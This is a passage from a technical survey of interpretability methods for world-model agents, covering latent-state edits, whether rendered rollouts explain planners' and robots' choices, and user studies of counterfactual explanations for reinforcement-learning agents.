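Here $\delta_0$ is the edit, $\delta_k$ is the resulting change after $k$ steps, and each $J$ is the matrix that describes how one step of the model transforms a small change. The four original directions, carried forward this way, captured 86.9% to 97.4% of the change after one step. Chen and Liu found the same pattern in a second type of recurrent network. Someone who kept measuring the change along the original directions would conclude that the edit had nearly vanished, even though it was still affecting the rollout.

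These experiments use a world model without an agent. The discs move freely, all actions are zero, and no actor or planner uses the predictions. The model's training also included altered trajectories, which may have made it easier to edit. Each trained copy needs its own four directions, and nobody has shown that so few would be enough for a model that learns from video.

### Dreamer and driving agents

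Interventions that change the chosen action are rare for the kinds of agent in which world models matter most. One experiment on a driving model clearly qualifies. Work by Tas and Wagner may also qualify, since *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as using sparse autoencoders to interpret or control a car's motion. No such experiment on a Dreamer-type agent is known, though one may exist.

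The closest attempt on Dreamer, *RolloutFaith* (2026), tested rollouts rather than actions. It applied eleven editing methods to Dreamer 3 in Crafter and scored each on three measures. Of the 33 results, 32 were statistically indistinguishable from zero and the other was slightly negative. Chance alone would produce about one or two such deviations in 33 tests. The edits may have had no detectable effect because the information is spread over many directions, as it is in V-JEPA 2, or because the editing methods are poor.

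In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) changed the decisions of GTRS, a driving model that scores a fixed set of candidate paths and picks the best. GTRS has separate outputs for qualities such as progress, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. It resembles a planner but doesn't roll out latent states. Motzkus and Bernhard trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors that feed the scoring outputs, then measured how much each output changed when they set one feature to its average value.

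A feature for a car close ahead influenced the traffic-light score. The proposed explanation is that cars often stop close together at lights, so the model learned to use a nearby car as evidence about the light. This finding gives more specific insight into the agent's reasons than a probe could, because it links a feature to a score that helps determine the agent's choice.

Motzkus and Bernhard then switched off three features that seemed to have a harmful influence on several outputs. The model chose more cautious paths:

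| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |

Part of the improvement makes up for damage from the autoencoder, since the original model scored 0.524 without it. The edit clearly affected the choice of path, but it doesn't explain the earlier, riskier choices. The paper doesn't establish what the three features represent. It also doesn't report switching off three random features for comparison, which matters because many disturbances might make a driving model slower and therefore safer.

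Researchers have done more of these interventions on vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into robot actions. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) steers robots by fixing selected internal units at chosen values. But *STAGE* (2026) shows that an edit can change an action without producing the intended one. The researchers took 100 pairs of instructions with different target objects and copied the model's internal state for one instruction into its run on the other. This changed the action by 1.135 on average, almost as much as the 1.290 that separated the actions for the two instructions. Yet the action moved closer to the intended one in only 37% of cases, and its average distance from the intended action rose slightly to 1.344. The researchers could decode the target from these states, but they caution that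 the failed edit doesn't prove the model ignores the target.

### States the agent would never encounter

Any of these results could be misleading if the edit creates a state that never occurs when the agent runs normally. In the toy agent, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are always equal, so changing just one creates such a state. Suppose the actor also had a rule that stopped the paddle whenever the copies disagreed. The rule would never apply in normal play, but it would stop the paddle after an edit to $z_2$. The inspector would wrongly conclude that the agent uses $z_2$ to locate the ball.

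Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such a mechanism a hidden pathway and construct a small network that has one. It sorts inputs into classes A and B, and one of its units computes

$$u = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

The natural states are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$ for class A, and $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ for class B. The unit $u$ is zero for all four. A common way to turn B into A is to add the difference between the class averages, here $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0,\,-0.5)$. This changes the first B state to $(0.5,\,0.5,\,1,\,-0.5)$, which gives $u = 0.5$. That unit alone flips the network's decision to A, as predicted, but the network never uses this mechanism for real inputs.

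An unnatural state can also be harmless if the direction in which it is unusual doesn't affect the output of later layers. Whether the problem matters depends on the claim, and an edit that seems harmless in one context may change behaviour in another. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report how far edited states depart from natural ones and test edits in varied contexts. They also trained an editing method to stay close to natural states, which reduced the departure from 0.032 to 0.007 on a synthetic task without lowering the success rate. They note that staying closer makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

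A practical measure of the departure is the Mahalanobis distance, which *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting the reward models used to train language models, calculates for every edit:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

Here $a$ is the edited state, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of natural states. By default, the library flags edits with a distance above 2 and treats them as suspicious if they also have a substantial effect. A fixed threshold may not suit a world model. For a state of 192 normally distributed numbers, even natural states have a distance of about 14, so the inspector should set the threshold using unedited states.

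A simulator allows a more direct check. The inspector can show the model the altered situation, record the state it computes and compare it with the edited state. Liu and Chen confirmed that the model could predict the right future from such natural states, then used them as a reference. Chen and Liu found that editing also made the model's sensitivity to further changes more like that of the natural state, although the shift was very small in one of three copies.

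Researchers can also change the scene instead of editing the latent state. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested a driving model that also processes language on simulated roads with and without a hazard. A probe reliably distinguished the two, but in every scene with a hazard 8 to 12 metres ahead, the planned path still ran into the space the hazard occupied. At 8 metres the model usually braked almost to a stop, but too late. Changing the scene keeps the model in states it computes itself, but it can't separate pieces of information that always change together. For example, moving the real ball changes both $z_1$ and $z_2$, so only an unnatural edit can show which one the actor reads.

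## Does the agent act on the future it imagines?

Editing the Sokoban agent's stored plan changed the route it took, so the plan helped produce its moves. Whether the future shown in a decoded rollout also influences an agent's actions depends on how the agent's design connects rollouts to actions, though a viewer may assume that it does.

### Dreamer acts without imagining

After training, Dreamer needs only its encoder, sequence model and actor to choose an action. Deleting the dynamics predictor, the decoder and the reward and value heads would not change its actions. The encoder and sequence model are still parts of the world model, and they supply the latent state. Maes and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case for Dreamer when they write that agents trained in imagination no longer need the world model at all when they act.

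Suppose Dreamer turns left at a junction, and an inspector renders a rollout in which turning right leads into lava. The inspector produced that rollout after the agent turned, so it can't be a record of the agent's deliberation.

Rollouts do affect Dreamer's behaviour through training. In work by Lyu and colleagues, inaccurate rollouts left the actor unable to balance a pole. But the actor trained on rollouts from earlier versions of the world model, not the finished one, and those rollouts stopped after 16 steps. If the lava appears only at step 40, no single training rollout from the junction reached it, so it could have influenced the actor only indirectly, through the value head's estimates.

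The rendered rollout is therefore evidence of what the finished world model predicts will happen if the actor carries on. It suggests the hypothesis that the actor learned to avoid the lava. To test this, the inspector can remove the lava from the latent state and see whether the actor turns right.

### In a planner, the score decides

LeWorldModel uses a cross-entropy search to compare thousands of rollouts before it acts. It scores each rollout only by the distance between its last latent state and the goal's latent state. Two plans that end in the same state get the same score, even if one pushes the block on a long detour. Most frames in a video of the chosen plan therefore show steps that the planner did not score.

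Some frames may also show actions that the agent won't carry out. LeWorldModel carries out its whole plan, but V-JEPA 2's robot replans after every action. The later frames still matter to the robot's choice, because they lead to the end point that the planner scores. The film may therefore have shown the plan correctly even if events turn out differently.

The planner's reason for choosing a plan is that its predicted end point scored well. This is true by construction, but it is a good reason only if a smaller latent distance means more progress on the task. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* turns this condition into a definition. A latent space is aligned if, for any two plans $i$ and $j$,

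$$c_{\text{lat}}^{(i)} < c_{\text{lat}}^{(j)} \iff c_{\text{real}}^{(i)} < c_{\text{real}}^{(j)}$$

where $c_{\text{lat}}$ is the distance the planner computes and $c_{\text{real}}$ is the distance from the goal after the simulator carries out the plan.

To measure alignment on PushT, the researchers took 30 pairs of starting points and goals and drew 64 random plans for each. They ranked the plans by each distance and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

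| Version of LeWorldModel | Average rank correlation | Pairs with a positive correlation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without SIGReg | 0.03 | 14 of 30 | 2.0% |
| Ordinary | 0.28 | 24 of 30 | 49.3% |
| Also trained to infer the action between two states | 0.42 | 30 of 30 | 64.0% |
| Also trained to infer the action that leads towards a goal | 0.41 | 29 of 30 | 92.7% |

The last version includes the extra training of the one above it. If both distances followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.28 would mean that the planner puts two random plans in the right order about 59% of the time, and 0.41 would mean about 64%. Unlike probe scores, rank correlation separates the ordinary version from the improved ones. It doesn't fully explain success rates, since the last two versions have nearly the same correlation but succeed at very different rates.

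### Why a readable state can give a bad score

A probe can rescale what it reads, but a fixed distance can't. Suppose a latent state contains two numbers: the block's position multiplied by 0.1, and the agent's position. A linear probe recovers the block's position perfectly by multiplying the first number by 10. The planner uses the numbers as they are:

| | Block's distance from goal | Agent's distance from goal | Planner's score |
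|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1 | 2 | 0.01 + 4 = 4.01 |
| Plan B | 10 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

The planner picks B, which leaves the block ten times further from its target.

*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* derives a condition that rules out such errors. Let $\mu$ and $L$ be the smallest and largest factors by which the encoder stretches real distances, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest error in a predicted end point. Then

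$$\mu\, c_{\text{real}} - \epsilon \;\le\; c_{\text{lat}} \;\le\; L\, c_{\text{real}} + \epsilon$$

and the planner is certain to prefer plan $i$ to plan $j$ if $\mu\, c_{\text{real}}^{(j)} > L\, c_{\text{real}}^{(i)} + 2\epsilon$. Even with perfect predictions, if $L$ is twice $\mu$, this guarantee covers only pairs in which one plan ends more than twice as far from the goal as the other.

As the search narrows, the remaining plans become more alike and the guarantee covers fewer of them. Consistent with this, in a separate test on 15 pairs, the ordinary model's rank correlation fell from 0.40 among random plans to 0.23 halfway through the search and 0.04 among the 30 finalists. The most successful version's correlation fell from 0.54 to −0.01. The score can help explain why the planner preferred its finalists to a random plan, but it gives no task-related reason for preferring one finalist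 to another. This may do little harm if all the finalists are about equally good.

These correlations come from models trained for only one epoch, or one pass through the data. In a comparison that used longer training, the ordinary model succeeded 96% of the time and the improved one 98.7%. The real distance also included the agent's position and velocity, which aren't part of the goal of placing the block.

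Two other studies support the distinction between readable and usable information. One of them, *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026), compared latent and physical distances between pairs of PushT frames. Extra training that made the physical state highly recoverable raised the rank correlation between the two distances only from 0.13 to 0.18, while training the distances themselves raised it to 0.77.

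Physical distance isn't always the right target for a planning objective, because a wall can leave an agent many steps from a goal that is close in a straight line. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compared three planning objectives. The one that correlated least with spatial distance (0.44) had a success rate of 26%. The one that correlated most (0.99) succeeded 88% of the time, but the third, with a correlation of 0.82, succeeded 98% of the time.

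Searching over many plans also makes the chosen rollout likely to be too optimistic. If 300 plans are equally good and the model makes a random error in scoring each, the planner will pick the one whose score is inflated most. *pico-WAM* (2026) reports this optimism in a small model that can both imitate and plan. Even after training on branched data, the model predicted more progress on PushT than its plans achieved.

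A film of a planner's chosen rollout is thus evidence of the outcome it predicted for the plan, with a bias towards good news. To show why the planner chose it, the inspector has to add the scores and some rejected plans. The score can also be split along a probe's direction $\hat w$ for the block's position:

$$C = (\hat w^\top d)^2 + \lVert d_\perp \rVert^2, \qquad d = \hat z_H - z_g$$

Here $d_\perp$ is the component of the difference $d$ perpendicular to $\hat w$. If two plans differ mainly in the second term, the planner didn't choose between them based on the block position that this probe reads.

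### DreamSteer scores the pictures

*DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) uses decoded images to choose an action, unlike Dreamer and LeWorldModel. It combines three already trained models without training them further. The first, π0, is a vision-language-action model that proposes short sequences of robot actions. The second, a latent world model, predicts the result of each proposal, and a frozen decoder turns the predictions into images. The third, a value model, compares each image with the next and estimates the progress made on the written instruction. The robot executes the proposal with the highest total estimated progress.

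At each decision, DreamSteer compares 13 proposals: five from π0 and eight simple movements, such as moving left or closing the gripper. Each proposal lasts ten steps, but the system chooses again after five, so the robot may never carry out the second half of the rollout it selected. Each decision takes about 13 seconds.

On pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects, DreamSteer raised π0's success rate from 23.75% to 66.25% over 80 trials. It also raised instruction-following accuracy from 38.75% to 56.25%. When Cui and colleagues picked at random from the same 13 proposals, the robot failed, so the ranking mattered. Random choice is a weak comparison, though, because it picks a simple movement 62% of the time, and the simple movements alone never succeeded, even with ranking. Ranking the proposals by images from the wrong rollouts would better isolate the world model's contribution.

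Cui and colleagues also checked whether imagined images receive scores similar to those of real images. Across short clips, the rank correlation was 0.69. DreamSteer's task is harder because the proposals it ranks start from the same scene and may lead to similar images.

Here the rendered rollouts are evidence of what the system used to decide, because the value model received those images. Even a detail the decoder invented could have caused the choice. Saving all 13 rollouts and their scores gives a nearly complete record of the selection, but it doesn't explain why π0 proposed those actions or which part of an image raised its score.

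### Does a world action model need to generate the future?

A world action model is a robot policy that learns to generate both actions and future video, or the video's latent states. Some of these models generate video and actions jointly, and others generate the video first and derive actions from it. A third group learns to predict video during training but skips the prediction when acting, so there is no imagined future to render.

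In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) built all three kinds on the same video model. On RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, the version that acted without generating a future succeeded in 91.8% of attempts, compared with 90.6% for joint generation and 91.3% for video-first generation. Removing video prediction from training lowered success to 83.8%. Training on video prediction evidently helped, but generating a prediction when acting made little difference.

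Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, found that this holds only under familiar conditions. They compared joint generation with skipping the future on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Test | Future generated | Future skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.8 | 96.9 |
| Changed cameras, lighting, layouts and other conditions | 67.7 | 53.8 |
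| Ten demonstrations per task | 97.0 | 88.5 |
| New tasks, no training data | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| New tasks, training video without actions | 69.9 | 5.9 |

The joint model generates video by removing noise in ten passes, and its action network reads the video network's internal state after each one. Zhou and colleagues stopped the video network after the first pass, whose input for the future frames was pure noise. This kept nearly all the benefit on one group of LIBERO tasks. The other nine passes added at most 1.8 percentage points in any of four tests.

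The first pass may still contain a forecast. Like RoboJEPA's decoder, a video network that receives only noise for the future frames does best by predicting the average of the possible futures. The first pass could give the action network a rough forecast of this kind, which later passes turn into one sharp video that the actions barely depend on. *iWAM* (2026) builds a policy on this principle, whose actions depend on the internal activity of a single pass. If an inspector runs more passes on such a model to get a clear picture, the added detail did not affect the action.

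Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, looked for signs of prediction inside four world action models and three ordinary vision-language-action models. They trained sparse autoencoders on the models' internal states and labelled a feature as predictive if it matched later states or actions across many episodes. In LingBot-VA, which generates video first, 53% of the features in the part that represents the future were predictive. In the other world action models, between 6% and 17% of the features in that part were predictive. The ordinary models had at most 1.2% predictive features in any part.

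Mai and colleagues also measured how far robots moved objects they should have left alone. The average path was 0.02 to 0.17 for three of the world action models and 0.69 to 0.81 for the ordinary models. They see this as support for imagining the future while acting, but VLA-JEPA, which doesn't imagine the future when acting, disturbed other objects less (0.04) than LingBot-VA (0.17). LingBot-VA was tested on only one of the four groups of LIBERO tasks, however. Mai and colleagues describe their evidence as associative, not causal.

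### What happens when researchers corrupt the future?

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, directly altered the generated future while leaving the current frame unchanged. They used two policies whose action networks can read two future latent states. In one test, they mixed noise into these states, up to a strength of 0.5, while preserving their mean and variance. In the other, they swapped the order of the two states in time. The table shows the effects of the strongest version of each test.

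| | Change in actions | Drop in success |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, familiar or altered scenes | Under 1% | None of note |
| Swapped order, familiar scenes | 2.3–2.4% | 6–11% |
| Swapped order, altered scenes | 12.8–14.4% | 24–32% |

The swap shows that these policies use the generated future when they act, especially in unfamiliar conditions. Tang and colleagues conclude that the order of events matters and the exact content mostly doesn't, but the evidence for the second claim is weaker. Swapping two identical states would change nothing, so the policies must use some difference in content between the swapped states. Half-strength noise may also leave that content readable. Inserting the future of a different task, such as picking up another object, would test more directly whether the actions follow the content of the generated future.

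The actions may also depend on parts of the picture a viewer would ignore. *Making Foresight Actionable* (2026) disturbed a video model's internal states and found that actions could change in response to irrelevant regions of the background.

### Do the actions match the film?

A generated video can show success while the accompanying actions fail. In an example from *EVO-WAM* (2026), the video shows a stapler moving onto a scale. When the researchers ran the accompanying actions in a simulator, the gripper moved towards the scale but left the stapler on the table.

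To measure how often this happens, Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Achieve What You Imagined*, sampled 100 rollouts at each of four points in a model's training. As training continued, the share of films that ended in success rose from 18% to 50%. They then gave the actions from the same rollouts to a separate world model, which predicted success in only 6% to 13% of cases.

The true gap may be much smaller, because the low figure is also a prediction. On a real robot, before any further training, the policy succeeded in 43.4% of attempts, averaged over four tasks. This is much closer to the films' 50%, though the starting points and stage of training may have differed. Qiao and colleagues then trained the actions to agree better with the films and to reach a goal image, which raised real success to 75.1%. The disagreement was evidently useful for training, even if it overstated how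 often the films were wrong.

*GreenWAM* (2026) compared a policy's decoded predictions with what the cameras showed after each short sequence of actions. In 19 of 20 randomly chosen failures in familiar scenes, the policy correctly predicted the outcome, including blocks stacked in the wrong order, but acted anyway. Someone watching the predictions could have foreseen the mistake, but would have been wrong to assume that the predicted outcome was the robot's goal.

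These films are more accurate than Qiao's partly because each covers only one short sequence and starts from a fresh camera image. Qiao's films continued from their own earlier frames, so errors could build up. *GreenWAM*'s predictions were also less reliable in unfamiliar scenes, which had new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights. In these scenes, 13 of 20 failures came from how the policy represented the scene. In some of those failures, the policy reached for the wrong object and the film showed it doing so. The policy succeeded in 85% of the unfamiliar-scene episodes with the most accurate films, but in only 27% of those with the least accurate.

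When a world action model generates video while acting, the video is therefore reasonable evidence of what its next few actions will do in familiar scenes. A match between the video and the actions doesn't show that one caused the other, since a single network can produce both from the same internal state. Only interventions like the swapped frames can show that the imagined future affected the action.

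During operation, an inspector can still check each film against the next camera images. *World-Coherent Decoding* (2026) found that attempts with larger early mismatches failed more often. In *GreenWAM*'s altered scenes, attempts with accurate films in the first 100 steps succeeded twice as often as those with poor ones, so the check can give a warning in time to stop the robot.

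## Do people understand an agent better when shown what it imagines?

An accurate rollout helps an inspector only if they draw the right conclusions from it. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment on this question in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. They asked people why Dreamer 3 agents had failed and gave about half of the participants images from a world model. These images showed an imagined past rather than an imagined future.

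### A world model that runs backwards

Suppose a household robot turns left when its user wanted it to turn right. Its world model can predict what would have followed a right turn, but that doesn't explain the left turn. The user needs to know what would have had to be different for the robot to turn right. To generate a picture of that situation, Singh and colleagues added a reverse world model to Dreamer 3. It works in four steps:

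1. The user names the action they wanted, $a_t^\diamond$.
2. The ordinary world model predicts the state that action would have led to, $s_{t+1}^\diamond$.
3. The reverse model starts from $s_{t+1}^\diamond$ and generates an earlier state, $s_t^\diamond$, from which the action would have led there.
4. A decoder turns $s_t^\diamond$ into an image, which the user can compare with the real situation.

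The reverse model learns from the same recordings as the ordinary one, but in reverse order and without the rewards. Given an image and the action that produced it, the model learns to predict the image from before that action. Both models have 25 million parameters.

Nothing in this training directly requires the agent to prefer the wanted action in the generated state. By Bayes' rule, the reverse model learns

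$$p(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t) \;\propto\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\; \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the recorded agent's probability of choosing the action and $p(s_t)$ is how often the state occurred. The factor $\pi$ favours states in which the agent tended to choose the action, but a state can also be likely simply because it was common. An inspector can check by running the actor on the generated state. Singh and colleagues don't report doing so.

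### Four failed attempts to make coffee

For the experiment, Singh and colleagues built a kitchen and its surroundings in Crafter. The recipes included ingredients such as lava, so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. They trained four agents, each in a world that stayed the same during training, then changed one thing in each world and recorded the agent failing or taking an inefficient route.

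All 70 participants watched the videos and saw four snapshots from each, one from the moment the agent left the best path and three from random moments. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw a generated image with each snapshot. Participants then described the cause by picking one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

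| What had changed | With generated images | Without |
|---|---|---|
| A non-essential object was missing | 27.0 | 3.0 |
| An essential object had moved | 86.5 | 33.3 |
| Something blocked an essential object | 62.2 | 27.3 |
| An essential object was missing | 83.8 | 42.4 |
| All four | 64.9 | 26.5 |

The difference was statistically significant in every scenario. Participants with the images took about as long per scenario (3.55 minutes, against 3.68 without them) and reported a lower mental workload. They were also more satisfied with the error reports and gave higher trust ratings.

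The images clearly helped people find the cause, but possibly just by letting them look for differences between two pictures. Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted the agents, which had never seen an object moved, blocked or removed. The reverse model had learned from the same unchanging world, so its images tended to show that world. An ordinary screenshot of the original kitchen might have worked just as well, and a third group given such screenshots would have tested this.

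The method could even stop working if the models became more accurate. Suppose a stove has moved. Accurate models would keep it in its new place both when predicting the effect of the wanted action and when predicting backward from that result. The generated image would then look much like the real situation and explain nothing. The images in the experiment were informative partly because the models represented the changed world incorrectly.

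The scenario with the non-essential object most resembles the kind of problem someone inspecting a real agent might need to find. Removing the object disrupted the agent, which had come to depend on it even though the coffee task didn't require it. Even with the images, only 10 of 37 people identified the cause.

### Images in which the agent acts differently

Before reverse world models, researchers had used other image generators to show what would change an agent's choice. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) did this for agents that play the Atari game Space Invaders. The method looks for a small change to the agent's latent state that makes the agent prefer another action, and a separately trained network draws the corresponding frame. On average, thirty people rated the realism of these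 frames at 4.00 out of 6 and that of frames from the game at 4.97.

In a second study, 60 people tried to tell which of two agents had a fault. The faulty agent couldn't see its own ship, but both agents scored about equally well. Participants first watched a video of each agent, then examined ten explained situations per agent. Half of the participants saw generated images. The other half saw real frames from the agent's past games, chosen because the agent had a similar latent state but took a different action.

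| | Correct after the videos | Correct after the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 57% | 90% |
| Real frames | 63% | 47% |

Nobody in the first group could name the fault after the videos, but 60% could after seeing the generated images. The real frames probably did worse because they often differed from the original situation in many ways at once, including the number of aliens. The drop from 63% to 47% could be chance.

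This task was fairly easy to solve from the images, because those for the agent that couldn't see its ship never moved the ship. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) set a harder task in *GANterfactual-RL*. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards: one for the game's normal score, which favours eating blue ghosts, one for eating power pills and one for staying alive. Participants saw five situations per agent and had to name the objects that mattered most to its strategy. Their method learns to convert frames in which the agent takes one action into frames in which it takes another, much as image generators turn horses in photographs into zebras.

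People who saw no generated images identified an average of 0.8 out of three strategies. Those who saw images from Olson's method identified 1.18, and those who saw images from the new method identified 1.65. But the images didn't help people choose an agent for a high score or for long survival.

The comparison may favour the new method somewhat. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people per group but excluded seven from the group shown the new images, two from the group shown Olson's images and none from the group shown no images. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the images, which could apply only to the groups shown them. The people who remained in those groups may therefore have been more careful on average.

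Huber and colleagues also checked how often the generated frames changed the agent's action as intended. Their own frames did so in 46% to 70% of cases, depending on the agent, compared with 17% to 28% for frames from Olson's method. The true rates may be higher, because the agents normally receive four successive frames, which show movement, but in this test they received four copies of one frame. Olson's images helped people find the faulty agent even though most of the images probably didn't change the agent's action as intended, so people's success at a task is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

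*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) searches for alternative situations that the agent could reach. In the study, 121 people saw explained examples of two agents in a small grid world, then predicted what the agents would do in new situations without explanations. Those shown reachable situations were right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for those shown images from Huber's method. The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show whether either kind helped. When participants had to choose between a cheap but slow agent and a fast but costly one, both groups scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

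### Showing the outcome of another action

Another type of explanation keeps the situation the same and shows what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) trained three agents to play a driving game, each with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. At selected moments, they forced an agent to take its second-best action, let it continue for seven steps, and showed this path beside the one it had taken. Participants then judged which kind of reward mattered more to the agent. Some also saw bars that split the agent's value estimate for an action into the three kinds of reward. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

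| | First study, 115 people | Second study, 49 people |
|---|---|---|
| Driving scenes only | 31 | – |
| Alternative outcomes | 42 | 40 |
| Reward bars | 45 | 48 |
| Both | 64 | 63 |

The combination did significantly better than either explanation alone. The score expected from guessing is unclear. The example question offers two answers, which suggests 50%, but Amitai and colleagues describe 42% and 45% as better than random.

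Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether people can detect a wrong goal from imagined futures. But the alternative outcomes came from the real simulator, so they contained none of the errors that a learned world model and its decoder would add. The reward bars also require an agent with a separate value estimate for each kind of reward, whereas Dreamer's value head estimates only their total.

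*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) found no such benefit from showing alternative actions in the same driving game. Sixty people studied ten crashes and learned which earlier action the car could have changed to avoid each one. Half of them also saw what the car should have done instead. Both groups then looked at new crashes without explanations. The two groups identified the action to change in 42.2% and 42.6% of cases, and found a way to prevent the crash in 18.5% and 17.0%.

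These results may differ from Singh's because of when people had the explanation. Singh's participants could look at the images explaining a failure while working out its cause. The *ACTER* participants had to apply what they had learned to new crashes, which is a better test of whether they understood the agent. It is also harder, because they had to follow several moving cars over a series of steps.

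Explanations can also describe cause and effect. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, trained a world model that learns which variables influence which. In the strategy game StarCraft II, it explains why an agent builds a supply depot: the depot lets the agent build a barracks, which produces soldiers, which earn reward. In a test world with known causes, the model identified 99.3% of the dependencies correctly. The main experiments measured this accuracy and the agents' performance, not whether people understood the explanations. The method also needs a list of meaningful variables in advance, which an agent that learns from pixels doesn't have.

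### Confidence without understanding

People's own ratings are a poor guide to how much an explanation has helped them:

| | Effect on accuracy | What participants reported |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Higher | More satisfaction and trust |
| Huber and colleagues | Higher for strategies, unchanged for choosing an agent | No more satisfaction |
| Amitai and colleagues | Highest with both explanations | 53% ranked the combination last |
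| *ACTER* | Unchanged | More confidence |

The *ACTER* result is the most worrying for anyone supervising an agent, because people became more confident in their understanding without getting better at finding or preventing failures. Huber's participants understood more but weren't more satisfied, perhaps because of visual flaws in the generated images, which some of them complained about.

The increase in trust in Singh's experiment is hard to interpret because it is unclear what participants were rating. Both groups watched the same agents fail, so if they were rating the agents, the group shown images put more trust in agents that were just as unreliable. But one of the questions asks about "the tool", which people may have taken to mean the error report. Trusting the report more would have been reasonable, since the images did help them. To find out whether trust is deserved, researchers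 would have to include both reliable and unreliable agents and test whether explanations help people tell them apart.

### Rollouts as explanations

In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning through Introspective Explanations* (2024), Wenninghoff proposed showing people a Dreamer agent's rollouts directly. The prototype starts from one or more past steps and lets Dreamer 3 imagine what follows, with a predicted reward at each step and an estimate of whether the agent has reached its goal. The images are only 64 by 64 pixels and blurry. The imagined world also doesn't persist, so if the agent walks in a circle, the place it returns to may look different, which is a serious problem for mazes and route planning.

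Wenninghoff and Schwammberger (2025), in *Interpretable World Model Imaginations as Deep Reinforcement Learning Explanation*, use rollouts to try to tell whether a failure came from the world model, the value estimate or the reward prediction. At each step, their method compares predicted states, actions, rewards and values with each other and with the observed episode. They demonstrate it on several goal-oriented tasks. If a failure came from the world model, for example, a developer could collect more recordings.

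Wenninghoff planned two user studies. In one, experts would watch an agent and judge whether it could solve a task. In the other, ordinary users would predict its next actions and rate their confidence. No results from either appear to have been published. There is also no known study in which people use a world-model agent's rendered rollouts to predict its next action or detect that it has the wrong goal. Such a study may exist for robots or self-driving cars, where previews of planned movements are common.

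Such a study would need one group that sees only the agent's real behaviour and another that sees rollouts from a different agent. If people did equally well with the different agent's rollouts, the benefit would come from seeing the environment for longer, not from information about this agent. Some of the agents should have the intended goal, because otherwise participants could score well by always saying that something is wrong.

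### Choosing what to watch

Participants in these studies saw between four and twenty selected situations. LeWorldModel's planner can generate 9,000 futures for a single plan on PushT. Watching them all at two seconds each would take five hours, so an inspector can see only a small selection.

Amitai and colleagues ran each agent 200 times and chose four scenes. They ranked each moment by how much the agent's value estimate differed at the end of the two paths:

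$$I(s) = \big\lvert V(s_{k}^{\text{chosen}}) - V(s_{k}^{\text{other}}) \big\rvert$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps after the choice. They had also tried selecting scenes by comparing the value of the two actions at the moment of choice, but in those scenes the agent usually corrected the forced action straight away, so the paths looked almost the same. The selection mattered, because when scenes were sampled at random, people did worse than chance on the less informative ones unless they had both explanations.

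A Dreamer inspector could calculate the same score from imagined paths, using the value head. The score's weakness is that it depends on what the agent values. If a delivery robot is indifferent to knocking over plants, its value estimate will be the same whether or not a plant falls, so $I(s)$ will be zero and the inspector won't see the scene that reveals the problem. A search for wrong goals therefore also needs a criterion that doesn't come from the agent, such as how much the two paths change the surroundings.

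If the inspector can define failure in advance, a program can examine all the rollouts. *DreamTest* (2026) does this to find situations in which an agent is likely to fail. It runs $K$ rollouts for each situation and calculates

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t} P_k(\text{episode ends at } t)\; f_{k,t}$$

where $f_{k,t}$ is the predicted chance of failure at step $t$ of rollout $k$. On a parking task, this ranked real failures somewhat better than a classifier that read the model's latent state without imagining anything. The average precision was 0.156 against 0.121, where 1 would mean that every failure ranked above every success. An inspector could watch the rollouts with the highest scores first.

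Rollouts chosen this way show what can go wrong but not how often. To estimate the failure rate, the inspector needs a large random sample, and the real rate could still be higher if the model doesn't predict some failures.

### Plans that people can't judge by eye

A person may see a rollout clearly and still not know whether it shows a good plan. Olson and colleagues chose not to ask people to predict their agents' actions, partly because an earlier study of a strategy game had found the task very difficult. People in that study sometimes did worse than guessing because the agents succeeded in ways that seemed unintuitive. Someone viewing a rollout could mistake an unusual but sound plan for a fault, or miss a harmful one because it looks familiar.

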